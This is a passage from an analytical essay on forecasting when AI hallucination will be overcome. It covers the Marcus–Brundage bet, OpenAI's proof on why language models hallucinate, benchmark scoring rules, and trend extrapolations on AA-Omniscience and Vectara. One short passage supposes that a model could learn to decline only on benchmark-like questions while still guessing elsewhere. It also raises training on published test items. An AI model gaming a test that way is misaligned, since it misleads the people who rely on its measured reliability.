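But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so Brundage will give away $20,000 in any case and the result decides who picks the charity. If he thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does half as much good as a dollar to his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000, and his break-even probability falls to about 83%. Both also say they want to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions. If Brundage values that, he might accept the bet at a still lower probability.

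The odds reveal much less about Marcus's beliefs. He would profit on average if the probability of AI doing eight of the tasks were below 91%, so he could have accepted the bet while thinking that AI would probably succeed or that it had no chance. An update to the terms includes a warning not to infer his beliefs from the odds. His list of predictions for 2025, published shortly afterwards, is better evidence. In it, he was highly confident that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year, and said he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved.

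The tasks range from things an ordinary adult can do to work at the level of a Nobel laureate. Only some have much to do with hallucination.

| Task | Does it test factual reliability? |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, summarise it and answer questions | Yes, the summary may not include invented events |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Partly, the answers must be reliable |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Yes, with no "obvious hallucinations" |
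| Learn almost any new video game within hours | No |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Yes, with no invented cases |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | No, though it tests reliability of another kind |
| Write Pulitzer-level fiction and non-fiction | Only by implication, in the non-fiction |
| Write Oscar-level screenplays | No |
| Make Nobel-level scientific discoveries | Only by implication |
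| Convert mathematical proofs into a form that software can check | No |

Three failures are enough for Brundage to lose the bet, so he can win even if AI fails two of the three tasks that explicitly forbid hallucination. He would lose if AI failed at the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries, even if it no longer hallucinated. If he were certain of the other seven tasks, he would still need a 91% chance that AI will manage at least one of those three, or about 55% for each if they are independent and equally likely. The two men may therefore disagree mostly about exceptional creative and scientific work.

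Under the bet's terms, the judges, whom both men must accept, must assess what is technically feasible at modest cost, for example with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They shouldn't count a task as failed merely because nobody has built a system for it, but ten completely separate systems wouldn't qualify. The judges have broad discretion and may take months to decide, so there is no official score yet.

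Of the three tasks that forbid invention, the legal briefs look closest to being achieved. In HalluHard, about a third of the claims that leading models made on legal questions in late 2025 lacked support from the cited source, even with web search. But the bet forbids only invented cases. One invented case would spoil a brief, but a program can look up every case in a legal database before the brief goes out, and the budget easily allows this. The terms don't mention real cases cited for points they don't support, so the judges would have to decide whether a brief with such an error was still "cogent".

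For the biographies and obituaries, only "obvious" hallucinations count, but the writing must match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. The researcher at Epoch AI asked Claude Opus 4.5 for something comparable, a publishable article based on supplied data. The article looked fine on the surface, but its style and facts were "off" enough that the researcher would rather have started again. They gave AI a 5% chance of managing this by the end of 2026. Anthropic has released better models since, and an article about data isn't an obituary, but this suggests that quality could hold AI back on the biographies and obituaries as much as hallucination does. HalluHard has no equivalent of the film task. The terms require a film that is new to the system and forbid it to read reviews, because a model that has read them could appear to understand a film it hasn't followed.

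The mathematical task has the clearest threshold because Marcus and Brundage clarified it after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. Litt had discussed them with Ernest Davis, who originally framed the task. AI must convert 20 out of 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics. To have even odds of a perfect score, a system would need a success rate of about 97% on such proofs. The obituary task has no numerical threshold, so it is much harder to say how close AI is to meeting it.

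### Marcus's yearly predictions

Marcus has also made predictions with shorter deadlines. In March 2024 he posted seven for that year, including that there would be "no robust solution to hallucinations". At the end of the year he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible exception for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. For 2025 he predicted with high confidence that hallucinations would "continue to haunt generative AI".

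Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reviewed the 2024 list at Marcus's request and gave it 3.25 out of 7. He wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which of the two better described what had happened. The opposite of a price war, for example, is a market in which AI companies rarely have to cut prices to compete, and Habryka agreed that Marcus's prediction was closer to the truth. He also counted the prediction about hallucinations as unambiguously correct.

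The two men disagreed most sharply about the prediction "No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". Habryka marked the broad claim false because he considered the reasoning models of 2024 a huge advance. Marcus replied that he had named GPT-5 as an explicit yardstick when practically everybody expected it soon, and that it hadn't come out. That part of the prediction was bold, since one prediction market in January 2024 gave a 76% chance that GPT-5 would arrive before 2025.

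Habryka's method is useful for exposing predictions that could hardly fail, but its results depend heavily on how the scorer words the opposite. Marcus had predicted "modest lasting corporate adoption". Habryka's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest of any technology in American history, and he chose the second. A plainer opposite would have been that adoption would not be modest or would not last. Others objected that companies trying out AI is different from lasting adoption, which no one can judge after a year.

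Marcus predicted that hallucinations would remain a serious problem throughout 2025, and they clearly did. Leading models still got some everyday answers wrong and did far worse on specialised questions. Marcus deserves some credit for this, because Suleyman and Habib, who both worked in the industry, had said the opposite.

Marcus deserves only limited credit because his prediction allowed for almost any amount of progress short of a full solution. Even if developers had cut the rate of false answers from 20% to 2% in a year, he could still have said that hallucinations "haunted" the technology and that there was no robust solution. Readers could therefore have learned very little from the prediction about whether models would be good enough for a law firm by December.

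Renewing the prediction every year also produces an impressive record almost automatically. If a fix arrives in 2030, someone who has said "not this year" every January since 2024 will have been right six times out of seven without knowing when it would come. Marcus writes that AI will "presumably" solve its problems with factuality and reasoning someday, although he thinks current techniques are inadequate. He therefore disagrees with the optimists about how long a solution will take and what method will produce it, and he has not said when he expects one.

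## OpenAI's argument about why models hallucinate, and whether it rules out a fix

Marcus expects a solution someday, but others expect none. Bender said in 2023 that hallucination couldn't be fixed. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on a podcast that "There are always going to be hallucinations", according to IBM Think. Some people who say "never" cite mathematical proofs, and if those proofs do show that hallucination is unavoidable, every forecast that gives a date for overcoming it is wrong.

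In September 2025, three OpenAI researchers and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech released *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). The researchers prove that a certain kind of model must make errors, but they deny that hallucinations are inevitable.

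### Writing true statements and recognising them

The proof applies to a language model after pretraining, when it has learned to imitate a huge body of text but developers have not yet adjusted its answers. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, so the model can't be copying other people's mistakes.

The argument begins with sorting statements into valid and invalid, a task that looks easier than writing them. Half the statements are true and come from the training text, and the other half are picked at random from all the plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this at least roughly, because it gives every statement a probability, and statements above some cut-off can count as valid. A pretrained model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would also be good at sorting. So where the statements can't be sorted well, a pretrained model must write falsehoods.

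The exact result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that a statement the model writes is false.
- err_iiv is the share of the pile that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements among all the plausible ones. The cut-off for sorting is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ (delta) is the difference between how often the model's own writing lands above the cut-off and how often the training text does.

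The proof takes the two kinds of sorting mistake in turn. Suppose the model sorts a false statement as valid. The false statements share half the pile equally, so this one makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. The model must have given it a probability above 1/|E|, so it is more than twice as common in the model's writing as in the pile, which is where the 2 comes from. Now suppose the model sorts some true statements as invalid because it gives them too little probability. If δ is zero, statements below the cut-off make up the same share of the model's writing as of the training text. True statements below the cut-off can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's writing, so the rest of that share is false.

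If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability. Every date then falls below the cut-off, so half the pile is sorted wrongly. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, less δ. A random guess is wrong at about the same rate, 364 times in 365. Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns that a model can learn, so sorting is easy and the bound allows an error rate of zero.

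The bound is informative only when δ is small enough to keep the right-hand side positive. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model produced text above the cut-off too often or too rarely, scaling the probabilities of that text down or up would improve its training score, so a well-trained model has little of this error left to correct. Later training has other goals and can make δ large. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the answers they want.

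This doesn't contradict Raza Habib, who wanted to preserve calibration to reduce hallucination. He meant that a model's confidence should match how often it is right, whereas δ measures whether its writing resembles the training text. A model that says "I don't know" whenever no date looks likely can stay calibrated in Habib's sense even though its writing no longer resembles that text.

### Facts that appear once

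Kalai and colleagues need to know how much the training text leaves out to turn the bound into a number. Alan Turing found a way to estimate this from the facts that appear exactly once. Suppose a text gives birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 of those mentions are of people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. By Turing's estimate, there is about a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone whose birthday hasn't appeared yet. A model that states birthdays as readily as its training text does will therefore give a date for such people about 20% of the time, and that date will nearly always be wrong.

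So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The errors are about people whose birthdays weren't in the training data. The once-seen facts only indicate how many of those errors to expect, and a model could memorise all 200 of them perfectly. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) proves this lower bound by treating each missing birthday as if it were drawn at random after training ends, which is valid because training can't depend on a date that isn't in the data.

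The formal version holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, sr is the share of them that state a once-seen fact, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. With a hundred million examples and 364 wrong dates, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, so 20% becomes 18%. With a million examples they subtract about 12 points. With the 1,000 in the example above, the formula guarantees nothing, although the intuition still holds.

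The theorem assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to any other answer. Birthdays fit this assumption well. Capital cities appear so often that sr is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Academic references fit badly. Most papers appear in many places, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. Errors in counting letters also come from the model's limitations. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts them correctly. Better models or a lookup can remove errors like these, and no theorem rules that out.

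### What the earlier proofs assume

Kalai and Vempala proved a version of the once-seen result in 2024, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They assumed a calibrated model and facts that follow no pattern, and left out users' questions and the option of saying "I don't know". The 2025 proof adds both. Pretrained models still err when the training text contains plenty of "I don't know", because a calibrated model gives that answer only about as often as it appears in the text.

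Ziwei Xu and colleagues made a different argument in *Hallucination Is Inevitable* (2024). They assume that a model can be any computer program and that every question has exactly one correct output, and they count any other output as a hallucination. No program can learn every possible set of correct outputs, so every model fails somewhere. This argument covers many more systems than the OpenAI proof, but it doesn't show how often a model fails on questions that people ask. It also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is the correct output, though most users wouldn't call it one.

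Other theorists have found a trade-off rather than an impossibility. Kalai and colleagues summarise work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which found that a model going beyond its training data either produces some invalid statements or fails to produce the full range of valid ones.

Kalai and colleagues offer a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination can never be eliminated. They describe a program that has a database of answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is close to useless as an assistant, so the dispute is really about how much usefulness developers must give up to reach a given error rate.

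### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that developers haven't trained models to decline more often because of how tests are scored. When a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. Under this scoring, guessing never scores worse than declining, however unsure the model is.

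In OpenAI's post about the paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini is slightly more accurate. Out of every 100 questions, it answers 51 more than the cautious model, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. The cautious model isn't reliable either, since more than half of the answers it gives are wrong. The comparison shows that accuracy can hide a large difference in errors. But because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to guess, it doesn't show that accuracy tests caused that difference.

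### A rule that makes declining worthwhile

The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a right answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses L points, then a model that is right with probability *q* has an expected score of *q* − L(1 − *q*) from answering. This is above zero only when *q* is greater than L/(1 + L). For the model to answer only when its confidence is above a chosen level *t*, L/(1 + L) must equal *t*, which gives L = *t*/(1 − *t*).

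For *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average by answering, one that is 60% sure loses 0.6, and one that is exactly 75% sure breaks even. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty here as 2, which is a slip, and the 2026 version has 3.)

Applied to the SimpleQA results, the rule gives these scores per 100 questions:

| Confidence required | Cost of a wrong answer | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
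|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 1 | −4 | −51 |
| 75% | 3 | −56 | −201 |
| 90% | 9 | −212 | −651 |

A program that declined every question would score zero and beat both models under every scoring rule except the first. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty. Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the scoring rule in the question, as exams with negative marking do, so that a model can decide whether to guess based on the penalty.

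For the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried this on four models with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows accuracy when the question doesn't mention scoring, then the score when it states a rule equivalent to a one-point penalty.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score under stated rule | Same, with safeguard |
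|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for all four models if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it for all four if they looked at the penalised score. Telling the models the rule also helped, even without the safeguard. Grok 4 scored 22 under a one-point penalty it knew about, and would have scored 2 if it hadn't known. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models still scored below zero without the safeguard, because knowing the rule didn't fix their overconfidence.

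There is some evidence that scoring has begun to change. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Artificial Analysis's second score works the same way. Under both, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. But of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth, WildBench, might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. The 2026 version of their paper repeats this finding, but the review relies on leaderboards and a model card from 2025, so it is weak evidence about what benchmark designers have done since.

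Developers such as OpenAI also decide what to reward in their own training, whatever the benchmarks reward. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and it is more comfortable for an AI company to blame the tests than an inherent flaw in its models. This doesn't affect the proof, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to be careful with the claim that public benchmarks are the main obstacle.

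### Errors that a better scoring rule might miss

Two preprints from July 2026 describe hallucinations that missing facts alone don't explain. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, except for one fact that ruled one of them out. Across 2,925 questions and eight model set-ups without web search, error rates ran from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many errors remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues also describe a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed.

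A model that follows the wrong association may have high confidence in its answer, so rewarding it for declining to answer when unsure wouldn't necessarily help. But the questions were designed to mislead models, and very few of them misled the best set-up, so these errors don't look mathematically unavoidable.

In the other preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that one false claim in a long answer leads to the next, and that this effect is stronger in larger models. Kalai and colleagues' bound can't show whether this happens, because they count a response with any falsehood in it as one error. Chakrabarti tested openly available models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). On a test of long factual answers, the smallest model in the Qwen3 family hallucinated on 63% of claims at the start of a response, and the largest on 11%.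 By the end, the smallest model's rate had risen by 14% in relative terms and the largest's by 153%.

In Chakrabarti's figures, the largest model gets worse faster than the smallest over a response but is far better throughout. By the end, the largest is at roughly 28% and the smallest at about 72%. The figures therefore don't support his summary, "Bigger language models are less reliable", in the ordinary sense.

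The finding about chains of errors is more worrying. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.7 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported, compared with about 1.1 times in the smallest model. The model's uncertainty jumped at the first fabrication, then halved within one token (a word or piece of a word). A common detection method, which samples several answers and checks whether they disagree, gave a signal about 30% weaker on the follow-on fabrications than on the first. If this holds for leading models, which Chakrabarti didn't test, training a model to decline to answer when unsure would work better on short questions than on long reports, unless the training also prevents the first error.

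Chakrabarti also removed 35% to 74% of the later hallucinations by having a stronger model follow the weaker one's writing and lower the probability of word choices where the two models' disagreement was most unusual. The method requires a stronger model, so it is less useful to developers building the best one.

### What this means for a date

None of these proofs supports the claim that a complete system will never stop hallucinating. The OpenAI bound also formally applies to models with search, but search changes its inputs, because a model that can look up a birthday can also tell the right date from the wrong ones. Training a model to decline to answer makes δ large, and the bound then permits an error rate of zero. Still, no system can answer every question correctly, since some have no available answer.

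The scoring rule also makes forecasts easier to interpret. A model with accurate confidence that answers only when it is at least 80% sure will be wrong in at most 20% of its answers, which is the threshold Marcus attributed to Suleyman. The penalty for a wrong answer would have to be 4 points to set that limit, 19 points for a limit of 5%, and 99 points for 1%. The date on which a model gets under 5% therefore depends partly on how many questions its developer lets it leave unanswered.

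Part of the fix could come quickly, because rewriting a scoring rule takes far less time than inventing a new kind of model. Kalai and colleagues also argue that recognising its limits can be easier for a small model than for a large one. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori. Giving models accurate confidence would take longer, and the four models in the 2026 experiment lacked it. Changing pretraining is riskier. Vempala told IBM Think that developers could penalise "I don't know" less during pretraining, but that nobody fully understands why the present method works so well, so the change might make models worse overall.

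Users may be the tightest constraint on a fix. An assistant that declined half of all questions, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA, would lose customers to one that answered everything confidently, at least until they noticed the errors. The mathematics doesn't show how long that would take.

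## Extending a falling hallucination rate into the future

A forecaster can avoid guessing what developers or users will do by plotting the hallucination rates of past models and extending the trend line to zero. Jakob Nielsen, a specialist in software usability, did this in *AI Hallucinations on the Decline* (2025), and his line reached zero in February 2027.

His rates come from a public leaderboard on the website Hugging Face. Each model summarises the same documents, and HHEM-2.1, a detection program from the company Vectara, flags summaries that the document doesn't support. Nielsen found release dates for 72 of the leaderboard's 102 models. His regression line falls by three percentage points a year. He drew a second line through the 62 models whose size he could estimate, and it falls by three points for every tenfold increase in parameters. That line reaches zero at about 10 trillion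 parameters, a size he also expected models to reach around 2027.

The second result adds little support to the first, because both lines use the same leaderboard and Nielsen assumed that models grow a hundredfold every two years, or tenfold a year. On that assumption, a drop of three points per tenfold increase in model size is the same as a drop of three points a year.

Nielsen himself didn't believe the projected zero, and made the much weaker forecast that hallucinations would be "an insignificant issue" in most domains by 2027. He warned that the data varied too much for the line to be a true predictor, and that the last edge cases always take longer than people expect.

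The line also describes the average model on the leaderboard, not the best one. A line that falls three points a year and reaches zero in February 2027 must have been at about 6% in February 2025, when Nielsen published it. OpenAI's o3-mini was already at 0.8%. Falling at three points a year, its rate would have dropped below zero after about three months.

### The choice of curve

Suppose a hallucination rate falls from 30% to 15% in a year. At least three curves fit those two points.

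| Year | Straight line | Halving every year | Falling towards a floor of 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 0% | 7.5% | 9.4% |
| 3 | – | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 4 | – | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 | – | 0.9% | 6.2% |

The straight line reaches zero after one more year. Repeated halving takes four more years to get below 1% and never reaches zero. The last column is based on the assumption that 24 of the original 30 errors were on easy questions and six were on questions that no new model learns to handle. The easy errors shrink quickly, so the first year looks just as good, but the rate never falls below 6%.

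Nielsen's line fell from about 9% to 6% in the year before he published. It would pass 1% in October 2026 if it kept falling by three points a year, but not until the summer of 2029 if it kept falling by a third each year. A forecaster can't tell from one year's change which of these to expect.

One straight-line extrapolation has already failed. Nielsen cites a study in which ChatGPT invented 40% of its references with GPT-3.5 and 29% with GPT-4, which he says came out half a year later. If the rate had kept falling at that speed, ChatGPT would have stopped inventing references around the middle of 2024. In HalluHard, leading models without web search still often gave faulty references in late 2025, although those questions were probably harder.

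### AA-Omniscience

Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis has published results on AA-Omniscience, its test of difficult factual questions without web search. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't get fully right. The table lists the most accurate model and the one with the lowest hallucination rate on each of five dates.

| Date | Version of the test | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
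|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Grok 4, 39% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% |
| March 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro, 56% | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 25% |
| April 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% |
| September 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% |
| November 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% |

A straight line from the first lowest rate to Artificial Analysis' April figure reaches zero in February 2027, the same month as Nielsen's line. The match is a coincidence and means little, as the next entry shows. MiniCPM5-1B, which topped the Jackson and colleagues leaderboard in September, is a tiny model. Another tiny model, Llama 3.2 1B, got only 7% of the questions right in March. A model that gets so few questions right can have a 1% hallucination rate only by declining nearly all the others, which makes it useless for answering questions.

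In the March leaderboard, Jackson and colleagues listed two older Claude models with hallucination rates of 0%, although one of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, had scored 48% in November. Neither model appears in the data behind the charts of accuracy and hallucination rates, so the zeros are almost certainly missing values. A forecaster who took them at face value would have concluded that hallucination had been solved, so the table above leaves them out.

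Google's models give a better picture of what has changed. The figures below are per 100 questions, rounded.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 55 | 22 | 22 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The hallucination rate fell from 91% to 50% between the first two models. (The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the fall as 38 points.) Gemini 3.1 Pro answered no more questions correctly than its predecessor, but it declined many that the older model would have got wrong. This helped users, who got about half as many false answers, but a developer can't repeat the gain for long, because a model that declines ever more questions eventually has few left to answer.

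### The 4.2% reported for Gemini 4 Carbon

Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate of any model that answers at least 45% of AA-Omniscience's questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* doesn't support this. On 1 November 2026, it listed a hallucination rate of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Voss cites a 7 November update, so Artificial Analysis may have revised Carbon's figure, but Voss more likely confused the two models.

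Carbon's net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 54. Together with the 11% rate, this implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 4.6% wrong. The last row of the table above comes from this calculation. "About 4%" is therefore nearly correct as the share of all questions Carbon got wrong, but it is not a hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' sense.

Argon's 4% also looks less impressive given its accuracy. It isn't among the top three models on net score, so it scored at most 46. With so few wrong answers, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It declined or only partly answered about half or more.

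Other reports have also confused these measures. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate because it has the highest net score, but that score also rewards knowledge. Voss writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of difficult questions, but Artificial Analysis' 22% for Grok 4.20 is a share of the questions it didn't get right. A forecaster who collects such figures from the news could easily fit a single trend to three different quantities.

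### Vectara's summaries

Nielsen's line is based on Vectara's test, which is much easier because the model is given the facts it needs. On that test, o3-mini hallucinated in 0.8% of its summaries, but it got 62% of the questions on AA-Omniscience wrong. Even if Nielsen's line had reached zero, it would have shown only that models can summarise a document faithfully. They would still have made things up when asked for a fact they didn't know.

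By October 2025 the best hallucination rates on Vectara's leaderboard were close to zero. TheDayAfterAI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports a typical score for a leading model at the time. Vectara then replaced its test documents with longer and harder ones. In July 2026, according to Voss, the leaderboard showed rates of 7% for GPT-5.4, 5% for a model from Mistral and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Joining the old scores to the new ones would make models appear to have become several times worse at summarising.

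Because of the switch, nobody can check Nielsen's line against the test he fitted it to. His milder forecast, that hallucinations would be insignificant in most domains by 2027, isn't due yet, but it looks doubtful for law. Voss reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases with citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. More lawyers using AI and more judges looking for invented cases could produce such a rise even while models improve. But the problem isn't insignificant if it led to a fine of more than $110,000 for two attorneys, as Voss also reports.

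### When the rate went up

In April 2025 OpenAI published results showing a rise in hallucination rates. On PersonQA, its own test of facts about public figures, o1 hallucinated on 16% of questions, its successor o3 on 33%, and the smaller o4-mini on 48%. A straight line through the o1 and o3 rates would have reached 100% by about September 2026.

OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong, and that small models such as o4-mini know less. It added that it didn't fully understand the cause. March 2026 data from AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs independently, fit OpenAI's explanation well.

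| Model | PersonQA: hallucinated | AA-Omniscience: right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 16% | 35% | 45% | 20% |
| o3 | 33% | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 48% | 25% | 60% | 15% |

Compared with o1, o3 answered slightly more questions correctly and declined to answer far less often. The o4-mini model also declined less often than o1, but it answered far fewer questions correctly. A trend line through the three models' hallucination rates therefore mixes a change in how often models guess with a change in model size, and neither change has to continue.

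Over a longer span of OpenAI's models, even the direction of the trend can depend on which measure the forecaster uses. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o had a hallucination rate of 38% on AA-Omniscience, while GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, had a rate of 87%. But accuracy rose from 20% to 52%, and the share of answers that were wrong, leaving out partly correct ones, fell from 61% to 45%. The newer model is less likely to decline a question it can't answer correctly, but the answers it gives are more likely to be right.

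The hallucination rate also depends on the reasoning setting. At its highest level of reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a hallucination rate of 80% and an accuracy of 44%. At the medium level, the figures were 61% and 38%. Choosing one setting over the other moves the point on the chart by 19 percentage points, equal to about six years of progress on Nielsen's line.

### Tests that keep moving

Like Vectara, Artificial Analysis has replaced a test that had become too easy. It cut AA-Omniscience from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for version 1.1, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It removed questions that models had mastered and the 600 it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new version even though the models haven't changed, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores from the two versions directly.

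Without such changes, a trend would mislead in the other direction. Models master the easy questions first, so progress is rapid in a test's early years and then slows on the questions that remain. Replacing the mastered questions keeps the test useful for ranking models, but it breaks the series of comparable scores that a forecaster needs.

Developers also respond to what a test rewards. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its overall ranking of models, with accuracy counting for 10% and a low hallucination rate for 5%. For a model with Carbon's results, guessing raises the overall score only when the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues asked for this kind of incentive, and it probably encourages developers to train models to decline to answer. But a model could learn to decline on questions that look like AA-Omniscience's and still guess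 elsewhere, in which case the falling rate would be a poor guide to hallucination in ordinary use.

Training on the published questions is easier to detect. When version 1.1 came out in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its public and private questions and found an average difference of only 0.2 points. If future models score much higher on the public questions, their developers have probably trained on them.

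### A date for 5%

A useful threshold has to limit both errors and abstentions. One candidate is answering at least 60% of AA-Omniscience's questions without web search and getting fewer than 5% of those answers wrong. The 5% limit has some basis outside AI, since Nielsen cites an estimate that American doctors misdiagnose 5.08% of adult primary-care patients, though a diagnosis and a trivia answer are hardly comparable.

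The model with the highest net score got about 46% of its answers wrong at launch in November 2025, 29% in March 2026 and 7% in November 2026. It answered roughly 67%, 78% and 63% of the questions, so part of the last drop comes from declining to answer more of them. The test also changed over that period, but the new version is harder for most models, so it is unlikely to have produced the improvement.

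From March to November, the error rate halved about every four months. The table extends that change with each curve.

| Threshold | If the straight line continues | If the halving continues |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of answers wrong | Late November 2026 | January 2027 |
| Under 1% of answers wrong | January 2027 | October 2027 |
| Zero | January 2027 | Never |

The curves nearly agree on when the rate will reach 5%, because it is already close, but they are nine months apart on 1%. The rate might never reach 1% if there is a floor, which mistakes in the test itself could create. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are faulty. If the share in AA-Omniscience is even a third of that, a perfect model would appear to miss the 1% threshold.

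A model will probably meet the 5% threshold soon. Artificial Analysis lists newer models from Google and OpenAI in November 2026, and one of them may already have met it. Allowing for a slowdown, a probability of about 75% by the end of June 2027 seems reasonable, if Artificial Analysis is still using version 1.1. The data don't support a date for reaching 1% or zero. They also don't support any date for specialised work with citations, because HalluHard, the best test of it, hasn't been running long enough to show a trend.

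## Epoch AI's forecast of when public text for training runs out

A forecast of when training text will run out needs two trend lines, one for how much text exists and one for how much developers use, whereas Nielsen needed only one, for hallucination rates. The predicted date is where the two lines cross. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI, predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026. *Position* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the date to between 2026 and 2032.

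| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text counted | Books, papers, code, news and filtered web pages | All public human text good enough to train on, including repeated use |
| Stock | 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |
| 90% interval for the stock | 4.6 to 17 trillion words | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
| Central date | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range of dates | 2023 to 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

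The 2022 version also gave later dates for lower-quality text (2030 to 2050) and for images (2030 to 2060), but most news reports repeated only the earliest date.

### How the model works

Nobody has a list of all the text on the web, so the researchers estimated the stock indirectly. For the 2024 version, Villalobos and colleagues took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a sample of web pages and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If one page in a thousand contains a word and Google reports 250 million results for it, Google's index holds about 250 billion pages, which was their median estimate (95% interval: 100 billion to 1.2 trillion). Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface they used, so the true number could easily be half as large. They then adjusted the amount of text for quality and repeated use.

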